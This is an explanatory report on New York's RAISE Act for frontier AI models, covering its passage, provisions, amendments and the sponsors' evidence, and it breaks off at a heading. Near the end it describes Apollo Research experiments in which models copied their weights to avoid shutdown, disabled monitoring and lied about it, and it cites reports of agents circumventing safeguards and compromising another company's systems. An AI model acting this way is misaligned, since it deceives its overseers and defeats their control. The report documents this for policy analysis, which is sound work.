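# New York's RAISE Act: Expert Input, Legislative Debate and the Agreement with Governor Hochul

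## What is the RAISE Act, and how does a bill become law in New York?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most expensive artificial intelligence models. It requires companies that build these models to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to report dangerous incidents to the state. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, introduced it in March 2025, and both chambers of the Legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it on 19 December 2025, on the condition that the Legislature rewrite it to resemble a California law, SB 53.

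The condition left New York with two texts, the June bill and the amended law. The two chambers voted for the June bill, and the letters, lobbying and floor debate of 2025 concerned that bill or its earlier drafts. Companies will have to obey the amended law from 1 January 2027. It keeps the duties to publish and report, but drops the June bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and carries much smaller fines.

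New York is still setting up the bodies that will administer and enforce the law. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the state's AI oversight office had hired Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as deputy director. The office opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

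### Frontier models and critical harm

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters. During training, computers adjust these parameters a little at a time while processing enormous amounts of text and other data. People in the industry use "frontier model" loosely to mean the most capable models of the moment. A legal definition has to be measurable, so New York and California both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Both states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

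The June bill added a cost requirement, so a model had to pass the compute threshold and also use more than $100 million of compute. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, the developer makes a reasonable estimate of that cost using average US cloud prices at the start of training, regardless of what it actually paid.

The thresholds use operations and dollars rather than a model's abilities, mostly because a developer knows roughly how large and expensive a training run will be before it starts. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and experts disagree about which tests matter. Bigger runs have also tended to produce more capable models. The dollar threshold keeps small companies out. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, interprets the two thresholds together as an attempt to cover only companies like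 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it similar abilities for far less money, a technique called knowledge distillation. MultiState notes that OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with ChatGPT. The bill therefore had a separate rule for distilled models. Falling prices also weaken the dollar test, since a training run that costs $100 million one year will cost less the next, and an equally capable model could then fall outside the law.

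The RAISE Act was meant, in words that MultiState quotes, to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all." The June bill targeted "critical harm", which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Biased hiring software and deepfakes, the usual subjects of state AI bills, fall outside that definition. Bores wanted separate legislation for other problems, and in the same week he introduced a bill on labelling AI-generated content.

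### The sponsors

Bores has represented the Upper East Side of Manhattan in the Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech, with a specialisation in machine learning, an unusual qualification for a state legislator. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, first as a data scientist and later as a lead on its US government work. He then moved to startups. One used AI models to help banks catch money laundering and terrorist financing, according to *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an October 2025 article in Transformer, which covers AI policy.

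Gounardes represents part of Brooklyn in the Senate. He had earlier fought technology companies over a state law to protect children on social media. He told Transformer that the lobbying against the RAISE Act was the most intense he had seen since social media companies tried to stop that law.

While the bill was waiting for the governor, Bores began running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assemblymember (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists him first among the co-sponsors.

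### The two California bills

Bores based the RAISE Act on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire outside auditors, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both chambers of the California legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public false comfort. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody was using the model in a risky setting. The New York bill kept both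 of the thresholds that Newsom had criticised but left out the shutdown requirement.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was Wiener's second attempt. When Bores introduced his bill in March 2025, SB 53 contained only the less disputed parts of its predecessor, which were protection for whistleblowers and a state computing cluster. Wiener added safety provisions after a group of experts convened by Newsom had reported, as MultiState had expected. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor. SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not ban the release of risky models.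 No state had such a law when the New York Legislature voted in June, but by the time Hochul took up the RAISE Act, she could copy from California's.

### From introduction to passage

New York's Legislature has two chambers, the Assembly and the Senate, and both must pass the same text. Apart from the governor's budget, only legislators and standing committees can introduce a bill, according to a New York State Senate guide. To save time, a member of each chamber will often introduce matching bills and move them forward together. These are known in Albany as "same-as" bills, according to *How a Bill Becomes a Law* (2025), a primer from Big I NY, an association of insurance agents. Bores introduced A6453 in the Assembly, and Gounardes introduced S6953 in the Senate three weeks later.

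Each bill went to a committee, A6453 to Science and Technology and S6953 to Internet and Technology. According to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*, sponsors can amend a bill as often as they like, and each amendment produces a new print with a new letter, starting with "A". The RAISE Act was amended twice in each chamber, so the June bill is the "B" print, S6953-B and A6453-B. Anyone checking an argument about the bill has to know which print it was about, because the terms changed. The March text set fines at up to 5% of a developer's compute costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, while the June bill capped them at $10 million and $30 million.

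Open States' tracking pages for the two bills, *A 6453* and *S 6953*, show that both "B" prints appeared on Monday 9 June. The state constitution requires a bill to be on members' desks in final form for three legislative days before a vote, unless the governor certifies that it is urgent, so the chambers could not ordinarily vote before Thursday 12 June. That day the Senate pulled its bill out of committee, sent it through the Rules Committee and passed it. The Assembly then substituted the Senate's bill for its own identical one and passed it. Such substitutions are routine because both chambers must pass the same bill.

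Few bills pass both chambers of the legislature. In 2025, legislators introduced more than 14,000 bills and passed 856 of them, about 6%, through both chambers, according to the New York State Assembly (2026). The RAISE Act had broad formal support. It had 48 sponsors in the Assembly, and BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists 17 in the Senate, including the Republicans George Borrello and Tony Palumbo.

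### What the governor can do

After a bill passes both chambers, the governor's staff often review it before the governor calls for it to be delivered. According to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025), this tends to take longer for controversial or legally complex bills that are not part of the governor's own agenda. The RAISE Act was both controversial and legally complex, and the Legislature delivered it on 9 December 2025, 180 days after the vote.

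The state constitution, as published by the New York State Senate, gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after it is delivered to her. If she does nothing while the Legislature is in session, the bill becomes law without her signature. After the Legislature's final adjournment, the bill dies unless she approves it within thirty days. New Yorkers call this a pocket veto, and it is uncommon. Reinvent Albany's *The Bill Passed* describes competing legal theories about when the thirty days begin.

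In practice the governor can sign a bill as it is, veto it, or sign it with a chapter amendment, which is a second bill that the Legislature agrees to pass in exchange for her signature on the first. (The name comes from the chapter number the governor gives a bill in that year's laws when she approves it. The RAISE Act is Chapter 699 of 2025.) Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by a watchdog group, gives an invented example. The Legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but would look bad vetoing it, so she signs it in exchange for a promise that legislators will come back in January and set the limit at $12,000.

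The governor, the leaders of the two chambers, the bill's sponsors and their staffs usually negotiate the changes in private. Their agreement is informal and, as far as Reinvent Albany could tell, has no legal force, though the group knew of no chapter amendment that had failed. The first bill is the law until the governor signs the second. The June bill was therefore on New York's statute book from 19 December 2025 to 27 March 2026.

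The governor has leverage in negotiations over a bill because she can veto it. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they very seldom do, so a sponsor who refuses her changes will probably have to start again the next year. Hochul had signed 713 bills and vetoed 140 by the time she reached the RAISE Act, or about one veto for every five signatures (City & State New York, 2025). She also controls much of the timing because she decides when to call for a bill, and a December deadline leaves sponsors little time to negotiate.

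A veto hurts the governor too, particularly when the bill is popular, and legislators sometimes hold out because they suspect the governor is bluffing. Senator Brad Hoylman, who later co-sponsored the RAISE Act, told City & State New York in 2021, "It's a game of chicken until the very end." RCBizJournal cites a 2024 analysis which found that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo.

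Chapter amendments vary widely in how much they change. RCBizJournal describes them as a way to fix technical problems while keeping the law's core goal intact. Reinvent Albany agrees that they can do this, but warns that they can also gut a bill, with less press coverage than a veto would bring. The public sees the exact wording only when legislators introduce the second bill. Before then, the governor usually issues an approval memo, a short statement of her reasons for signing and the general direction of the changes. In her memo on the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Even specialists had trouble following the deal at first. In December, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal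 Preemption Debate* (2025) gave the new, lower fines correctly but still described the law as covering developers that spend over $100 million on compute. The amended law instead uses revenue, with the same $500 million threshold as SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

### Timeline

- 5 March 2025: Bores introduces A6453 in the Assembly.
- 27 March 2025: Gounardes introduces the matching S6953 in the Senate.
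- 16 May 2025: The Assembly prints the first amended version, A6453-A.
- 3 June 2025: The Senate prints S6953-A.
- 9 June 2025: Both chambers print the "B" versions, the text of the June bill.
- 12 June 2025: The Senate and the Assembly pass S6953-B.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53 in California.
- 9 December 2025: The Legislature delivers the RAISE Act to Hochul.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.
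- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with an approval memo.
- 6 January 2026: The chapter amendment appears in the Assembly as A9449; the Senate's S8828 follows two days later.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the chapter amendment.
- 21 September 2026: Hochul announces the oversight office's first full-time hire.
- 10 November 2026: The office opens registration for large developers.
- 17 November 2026: James announces the attorney general's AI enforcement unit.
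- 1 January 2027: The amended law takes effect, and large developers must have registered.

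## What would the bill passed in June 2025 have required?

The official text of the June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is five printed pages long, and more than half of it is definitions. All of the bill's duties fall on "large developers" of "frontier models".

### Which developers the bill covered

A model counted as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. A model distilled from one that passed both thresholds also counted if the developer had spent more than $5 million on compute to distil it, regardless of who had developed the source model. A model distilled from an already distilled model did not count, because the source model itself had to pass the 10^26 threshold.

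The cost figures include only the compute used in a model's final training run. Abandoned runs and preliminary experiments do not count.

A large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute training such models. Any company with one model over the main thresholds would automatically reach that total, so the total matters only for companies that distil. Bores said on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* (2025), released on 20 May, that a company could reach it with one $100 million model or with 20 distillations at $5 million each.

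Applying the definitions to four invented developers gives these results:

| Developer | Does it have a frontier model? | Spending that counts | Is it a large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, which has no revenue and has done one $120 million run above 10^26 operations | Yes | $120 million | Yes |
| Birch, which has trained two models from scratch at $60 million each | No | None | No |
| Cedar, a startup that spent $6 million distilling another firm's frontier model | Yes | $6 million | No |
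| Dunmore University, which has trained a $150 million model above 10^26 operations for research | Yes | $150 million | No, as long as the work is academic research |

Alder has to comply even though it has never had any revenue. Transformer named Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, as a likely real example.

Birch has spent as much as Alder, but the bill would have placed no obligations on it, even if both of its training runs used more than 10^26 operations. To count as a frontier model, each model would have had to cost more than $100 million by itself, and neither did. If Birch had made both by distilling a frontier model, both would have counted, and its $120 million in spending would have made it a large developer.

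Cedar has a frontier model but would have had no duties under the bill, because its spending is more than $94 million below the threshold for a large developer. It would have needed 17 projects of the same size to qualify.

Cedar's position resembles that of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bores told Labenz that the distillation rule was "largely in response to DeepSeek", and Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* describes it as a way to keep companies like DeepSeek within New York's rules. Bores acknowledged that the bill did not cover DeepSeek's V3 model, and said this was because the model it had learned from, in his account OpenAI's o1, had not passed 10^26 operations. But even with a large enough source model, DeepSeek, which reportedly spent about $6 million training V3, would have had no duties until its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million.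 The rule could therefore reach a rich company that distilled on a large scale, but it would have missed a cheap imitation of a frontier model, which is what made DeepSeek famous.

Dunmore's exemption applies only "to the extent" that an accredited college or university is doing academic research, so Dunmore would risk losing the exemption if it sold access to the model. If Dunmore sold all of its rights in the model to a company, the company would become the large developer.

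The bill applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company in California or China would qualify if New Yorkers could use its model, for example, Bores said, by getting it from an app store. He thought the definitions covered a single-digit number of companies, or perhaps slightly more.

### Critical harm and other people's crimes

The bill's definition of critical harm includes harm that the developer's use, storage or release of a model caused or "materially enabled". Bores told Labenz he thought that, under this definition, a developer would not be responsible for a chatbot's overview of how to build a nuclear weapon if the overview was no better than what a Google search turns up.

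Many of the scenarios that worried the sponsors involve a person misusing a model, so the bill included a rule for when a developer is responsible for harm someone else causes. Suppose a group makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help and kills 200 people. The deaths would count as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the attack and the group's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them. The developer must also have been reasonably able to prevent or limit the harm through a different design, better security or safety protocols.

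The word "probable" makes this a demanding test. A developer might foresee that someone would try to make a nerve agent without that being a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. Critics still objected to any responsibility for misuse by third parties, as in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*.

The bill used critical harm mainly to measure risk. Companies would have been fined for breaking its rules on planning, safeguards, release and reporting, even if nobody was hurt. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution could have had a disaster without owing a fine.

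### Before a model's release

Most of the duties would have begun when a developer deployed a model. The bill defined deploying as using a model or making it foreseeably available to others, except to train, develop or evaluate it or to comply with the law. A company that kept a model in-house and ran its customer service on it would therefore have deployed it. It is less clear whether using an unreleased model to help design its successor would have counted, because the exception for evaluation extended to "other frontier models" while the one for development mentioned only the model itself.

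Before deployment, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol and put it into practice. The protocol had to describe:

- reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked
- security measures against theft or misuse of the model, including by "sophisticated actors", which Bores said meant states
- in detail, how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm

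The bill would have required the tests to cover whether someone could misuse or modify the model, give it more computing power, combine it with other software, or use it to create another frontier model. The tests would also have had to cover whether the model could escape the control of its developer or user. The protocol would have had to make particular senior staff responsible for compliance.

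The bill let developers choose their own tests and decide what counted as passing. The same rules applied to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to models that stay on a company's servers. The question about modification would be harder for open-weight developers to answer, because they cannot watch what people do with a downloaded model or take it back.

The developer had to publish the protocol and send the published version to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It could redact passages where necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or the privacy of employees and customers, or where the law required confidentiality. The two agencies could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was deployed and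 for five years afterward.

The developer would have had to keep records of its safety tests and their results for the same period, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill did not require the developer to publish these records or send them to anyone.

### The ban on unreasonable risk

Under the June bill's strongest provision, a large developer could not have deployed any frontier model whose deployment posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A separate clause would have required appropriate safeguards against that risk.

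As written, the ban did not depend on what the developer had concluded about a model's risk. A company that tested carelessly, found nothing and released a dangerous model could also have broken it. People often described the ban more narrowly. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), it applied to a model that "the developer determines" would create such a risk, and Transformer likewise wrote of what a company's own tests found. Bores described it the same way to Labenz, comparing AI developers to cigarette companies that knew their products caused cancer and sold them anyway.

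The bill did not define "unreasonable". When Labenz asked how a company could know that it had tested enough, Bores's short answer was that legal standards often depend on what a reasonable person would do, which he called "totally unsatisfying". He added that any precise instruction would be out of date within months. This is a fair defence of the wording, since methods for testing models do change quickly, but the attorney general and then the courts would have had to work out the standard case by case. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

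### Reviews, incident reports and fines

The developer would have had to review its protocol every year to account for changes in its models' abilities and in industry practice. If it made material changes to the protocol, it would have had to publish the new version.

It also had to report safety incidents to the same two agencies within 72 hours of learning of them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. An incident could be a known case of critical harm. Four other kinds of event counted if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm:

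- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- the theft, leak, malicious use or escape of a model's weights (its trained parameters)
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

A developer would not have had to report that an agent booked the wrong flight, because an event on the list counted only if it provided that evidence of increased risk. An event could count even if it harmed no one. The duty also applied before deployment, so if hackers stole the weights of Alder's model before its release, and the theft raised the risk of critical harm, Alder would have had to report it. The report needed to include only the date, a plain description, and the reasons the event qualified.

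Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. She could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, depending on severity, and could ask a court to order a company to comply. The bill gave private individuals no right to sue over violations, but it did not change other laws, so someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence.

The bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, which made the effective date 19 March 2026. She signed the chapter amendment eight days later, so the duties in the June bill were formally in force for about a week.

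### What changed between March and June

The bill that Bores introduced, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was longer and in most respects stricter.

| | March print | June bill |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Whistleblowers | A ban on retaliation, with up to $10,000 per employee for each violation | No provision |
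| Plan before training | Required of companies about to become large developers | Not required |
| Maximum fines | 5% of compute costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Crimes committed by a model | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" |
| Misuse by other people | Counts if the developer made the harm "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts only if the harm passes the three-part test |
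| Total compute spending | Reported to the attorney general every year | Not reported |
| Avoiding liability | Contracts that shift liability to users are void, and courts can look past corporate structures set up to avoid it | No provision |

The June bill raised the maximum fines for companies that had spent less than $200 million training their frontier models and lowered them for companies that had spent more. The March version set the maximums as percentages of that total, which at $200 million come to the June amounts of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Alder, which had spent $120 million, would have faced at most $6 million and then $18 million under the March version. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

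A few changes made the bill stricter. The June bill made the homeland security division a recipient of protocols and reports, added actual critical harm to the list of incidents, and required developers to test whether a model could evade control. The $5 million minimum for distilled models had been in the March print's definition of a large developer, which required at least one frontier model costing that much. Moving it meant that cheaper distillations no longer counted towards a company's $100 million total.

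The June bill's largest cuts from the March print were the audit and the whistleblower section. Under the March print, an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked every year whether the developer was complying, and the developer would have had to publish the auditor's report with redactions. The June bill also dropped the requirement that the protocol be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer was following it.

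In the May podcast, Bores still described the audit as an essential part of the bill. He said the state was "largely letting the companies grade their own homework", subject to two checks, the audit and the reasonableness standard. Within three weeks, only the reasonableness standard remained in the bill. The June bill omits two of the four duties the sponsors had listed in their City & State op-ed, the audit and protection for people who flag risks (Bores and Gounardes, in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*).

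When the sponsors made the cuts is less certain. They amended the bill twice in each chamber, the last time on 9 June. The description of a 5 June podcast episode with Bores, Metacast's *Tame the Beast Now* (2025), still refers to audit and whistleblower "guardrails", which suggests the cuts came in the last round. This is weak evidence, because the description may be legally imprecise and the episode may have been recorded earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York* also lists both provisions, under the number A6453A, but its date and contents match the March print, so the number is probably a mistake.

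It is also unclear who asked for the cuts. MultiState reported that developers had concerns about the audit's cost and effectiveness, but did not name a company that wanted it removed. Bores later said that he had received another round of marked-up text after publishing the bill in March, and had then amended it in May and June. This sequence is consistent with a concession to industry but does not prove one. The timing was awkward because the expert group that Newsom had convened in California recommended third-party audits in its final report, published the week after the vote.

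According to MultiState, Bores dropped the whistleblower section because his office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in it. The Labor Law may not have covered all of it, because the deleted section was unusually broad. It protected contractors, corporate officers and even unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, and it applied to warnings about conduct that broke no law.

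Some accounts of the bill included requirements for third-party audits or reviews, which amendments had removed before the Legislature passed it. The Assembly's own press release of 13 June, the day after the vote, mentioned third-party review. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the requirements, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, told its readers that a qualified third party would have to review safety plans.

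### The drafts Bores sent to AI companies

Bores began consulting companies well before the bill was public. He told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, 2025) that he had sent a first draft to "all of the major developers" in August 2024, while SB 1047 was still pending in California. They sent back "red lines" (proposed edits marked on the text). He circulated a second draft in December and received another set.

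Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, describes an unpublished draft from around that time. The draft already included the audit and the whistleblower protection. Bores had left out the shutdown requirement and the new state board that SB 1047 would have created to update the rules, and he said that some of the criticism of the California bill had been in good faith. In March he told Pluribus News (*N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*) that he had also exempted universities and given smaller companies more protection, and that he hoped to win over many of SB 1047's critics.

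It is not known which companies replied. Bores told Transformer that some groups had offered "very substantive engagement", but neither that article nor Tech Brew's interview identifies them. The MIT Technology Review article quotes only one company, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and had opposed SB 1047. A spokesperson said the company could not comment on a bill that was not yet public, and that regulation should focus on specific applications instead of broad categories of model.

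Bores told Transformer that venture capital groups in California "decided to not engage in real red lines back and forth" and then spent money to kill the bill. He said this in October 2025, when the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision and it helped him to present its opponents as having refused to negotiate. His account is plausible, since the text did move a long way towards what developers would have wanted, but without the marked-up drafts, nobody outside those exchanges can tell which company asked for which change.

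Bores told Labenz that about as many commenters had asked for more specific rules as had asked the government to prescribe less, and he took this as a sign that the balance was "probably" right. A count of comments is poor evidence for that, because it gives a company that would have to comply the same weight as a member of the public.

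## How did Bores and Gounardes argue for the bill, and do their sources support them?

Bores and Gounardes made their case in a memo that accompanied the bill in March 2025, in their City & State op-ed that May, and in a series of press statements. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI models may soon be able to help cause disasters, such as a biological attack.
2. The leading companies know this and have promised to have safety plans.
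3. The companies are racing each other, so any company that keeps its promise risks losing ground to one that doesn't.
4. Congress will not act in time.
5. New York should therefore make a minimum level of safety compulsory.

In the memo, which MultiState quotes, Bores called AI "one of the most promising and dangerous technologies humans have ever developed". He described the bill's duties as the "bare minimum" that New Yorkers expect.

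Most of the op-ed's evidence concerns the first premise. The other premises depend on it, because if disasters were decades away, a broken promise would matter less and Congress would have plenty of time to act.

### Past misuse and predicted disasters

Bores and Gounardes began with misuse that had already happened. They wrote that people had used American AI models for surveillance in China, for scams run from Cambodia, and in a "global cybercrime network". On the day of the vote, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, repeated the list and linked to his sources, including a February 2025 Microsoft post about a group the company was pursuing. The group had used stolen login details to access AI services and make illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities. These cases are real, and they show that people get around AI companies' safeguards.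 But they are far below the 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage that the bill was about, and the bill would have done little to stop them.

The sponsors had to rely on laboratory tests and predictions as evidence of harm on that scale. Gounardes quoted the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks" and of society losing control of AI. He left out the next sentence, which notes that some experts expect harm on this scale within a few years and others think it is decades away. That disagreement was relevant to deciding whether New York had to act in 2025.

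The sponsors made very few claims about timing that anyone could later check. The op-ed refers to an "imminent future" of cyberattacks and bioweapons, and predicts that AI models will "code themselves" in a few years. Neither the op-ed nor the statements of May and June 2025 give a probability for any disaster.

A probability would have helped readers judge whether the bill was worth its costs. Lowering the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point is worth $10 million a year, before counting any deaths, while lowering it by a hundredth of a point is worth $100,000. The sponsors may reasonably have thought that nobody could honestly estimate such numbers, but then their case depends heavily on the bill being cheap to comply with.

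To support their prediction about coding, they pointed out that AI already wrote over 25% of Google's new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave this figure in October 2024 and added that engineers reviewed and accepted the code. The figure described ordinary programming under supervision and did not measure whether a model could design its own successor.

### The 72% figure

In their op-ed, the sponsors wrote that an AI model could produce plans for biological weapons that evaluators preferred to PhD-level experts' plans 72% of the time, with details that the evaluators could not find online. They quoted the *International AI Safety Report* accurately. The report was summarising a test that OpenAI ran on its own model, o1, and the test was narrower than the quotation suggests.

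OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, describes the evaluation. Experts compared pairs of written answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, one from o1 and one from a human expert with internet access. To make the comparison demanding, OpenAI drew the human answer at random from the three best that experts had written for an earlier study, and formatted it so that its style would not reveal its source. The evaluators preferred o1's answer 75% of the time for accuracy, 69% for understanding and 80% for ease of execution.

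None of these figures is 72%. The number may come from an earlier card that OpenAI published in September 2024 for a preview of the model. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

It matters more that the evaluators compared written answers about separate stages, and nobody tried to carry out a complete plan in a laboratory. A good written answer can still leave out the practical knowledge that makes an experiment work.

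The sponsors also did not mention that OpenAI had tested a version of o1 without its safety measures. With those measures in place, the model consistently refused to answer questions about some of the stages, so OpenAI did not give an overall win rate for that version. This makes the figure less alarming as a description of what ordinary ChatGPT users could get in 2024. The figure is still relevant to the bill because refusals protect the public only while a company keeps them working, and someone who stole the model's weights could try to train it to stop refusing.

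Based on its tests, OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It thought the model could not enable non-experts to make a biological weapon, because that requires hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI had rated the older GPT-4o low risk, although that model roughly matched the human experts in the same comparison. OpenAI therefore did not consider matching experts with PhDs on paper enough for a medium rating.

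The sponsors could have made a better argument from the trend. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a range of earlier models had produced no significant improvement over weapons plans people made using only the internet. Then o1 beat strong human answers about three times out of four. The op-ed includes only the o1 result, so readers could not see how quickly the models had improved.

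### "On the cusp"

The op-ed also says OpenAI "found" that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. OpenAI had used the phrase "on the cusp" in February 2025 in its *Deep research System Card*, about a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It repeated the phrase in April in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, and Gounardes linked to that card in his June statement.

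The part about experts was a finding, but the part about novices was a forecast that OpenAI based on several biology tests. The company expected its models to soon cross its threshold for high risk, which it defines as being able to help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI associates this ability with more frequent terrorism and requires strong safeguards before it deploys a model that has it. The sponsors presented the forecast as a result, but they did not exaggerate it, because their wording makes clear that the models had not yet reached the threshold.

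OpenAI's forecast was fairly accurate. In July 2025, the company released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as having crossed the threshold. It called this a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

By the time the op-ed appeared, the sponsors could have cited a stronger result than the 72% figure. In a study published in April 2025, an AI model outscored 94% of the experts who took the same test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Troubleshooting is much closer to the practical skill that OpenAI thought its models could not replace. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October update to the January report, included the result but described the evidence on biological weapons as "limited and contested". It warned that laboratory tests might miss much of what makes developing a weapon difficult.

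Models have improved considerably since then. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. Its results were strong but less conclusive on agentic tasks, which require a model to carry out a series of steps.

### Models that copied themselves

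The sponsors' evidence that a model might escape human control came from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception. In the op-ed, the sponsors wrote that models "told to pursue a goal at all costs" would try to copy themselves to new servers, and lie about it, if they thought they would be shut down.

Apollo published the experiments in December 2024 as *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. In the copying test, the researchers gave a model a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and told it to achieve that goal at all costs. They then gave it an ordinary task that involved reading files, including a memo about the company's plan to replace the model with one that had a different goal. The model could also see a way to copy its weights to another server. The company, servers and weights were invented, and the researchers recorded which commands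 the model gave.

Five of the six models that Apollo tested schemed in at least one of its experiments, but some of the behaviour was rare. According to the *o1 System Card*, o1 tried to copy its weights in 2% of runs in one test. In another, where o1 learned that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. When the researchers asked o1 about these actions, it denied them or gave a false explanation 99% of the time.

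Bores and Gounardes described the experiment more carefully than many people did, mentioning that it took place in a lab and that the models had received an extreme instruction. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that summarised the evidence in the sponsors' memo, called the experiments "real-world tests", which they were not. But the op-ed's "would try" suggests that the models usually behaved this way, whereas o1 did so in one run in fifty. Apollo also thought o1 was probably not capable enough for this kind of behaviour to lead to a catastrophe, though it had not designed its tests to answer that question.

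The sponsors could have strengthened their case by noting that Apollo saw some scheming even when it left out the instruction to pursue a goal at all costs. Including the instruction made the behaviour more common.

By 2026, lawmakers could cite incidents as well as experiments. The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* cites reports that OpenAI's agents had circumvented safeguards, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

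### Anthropic's eighteen months

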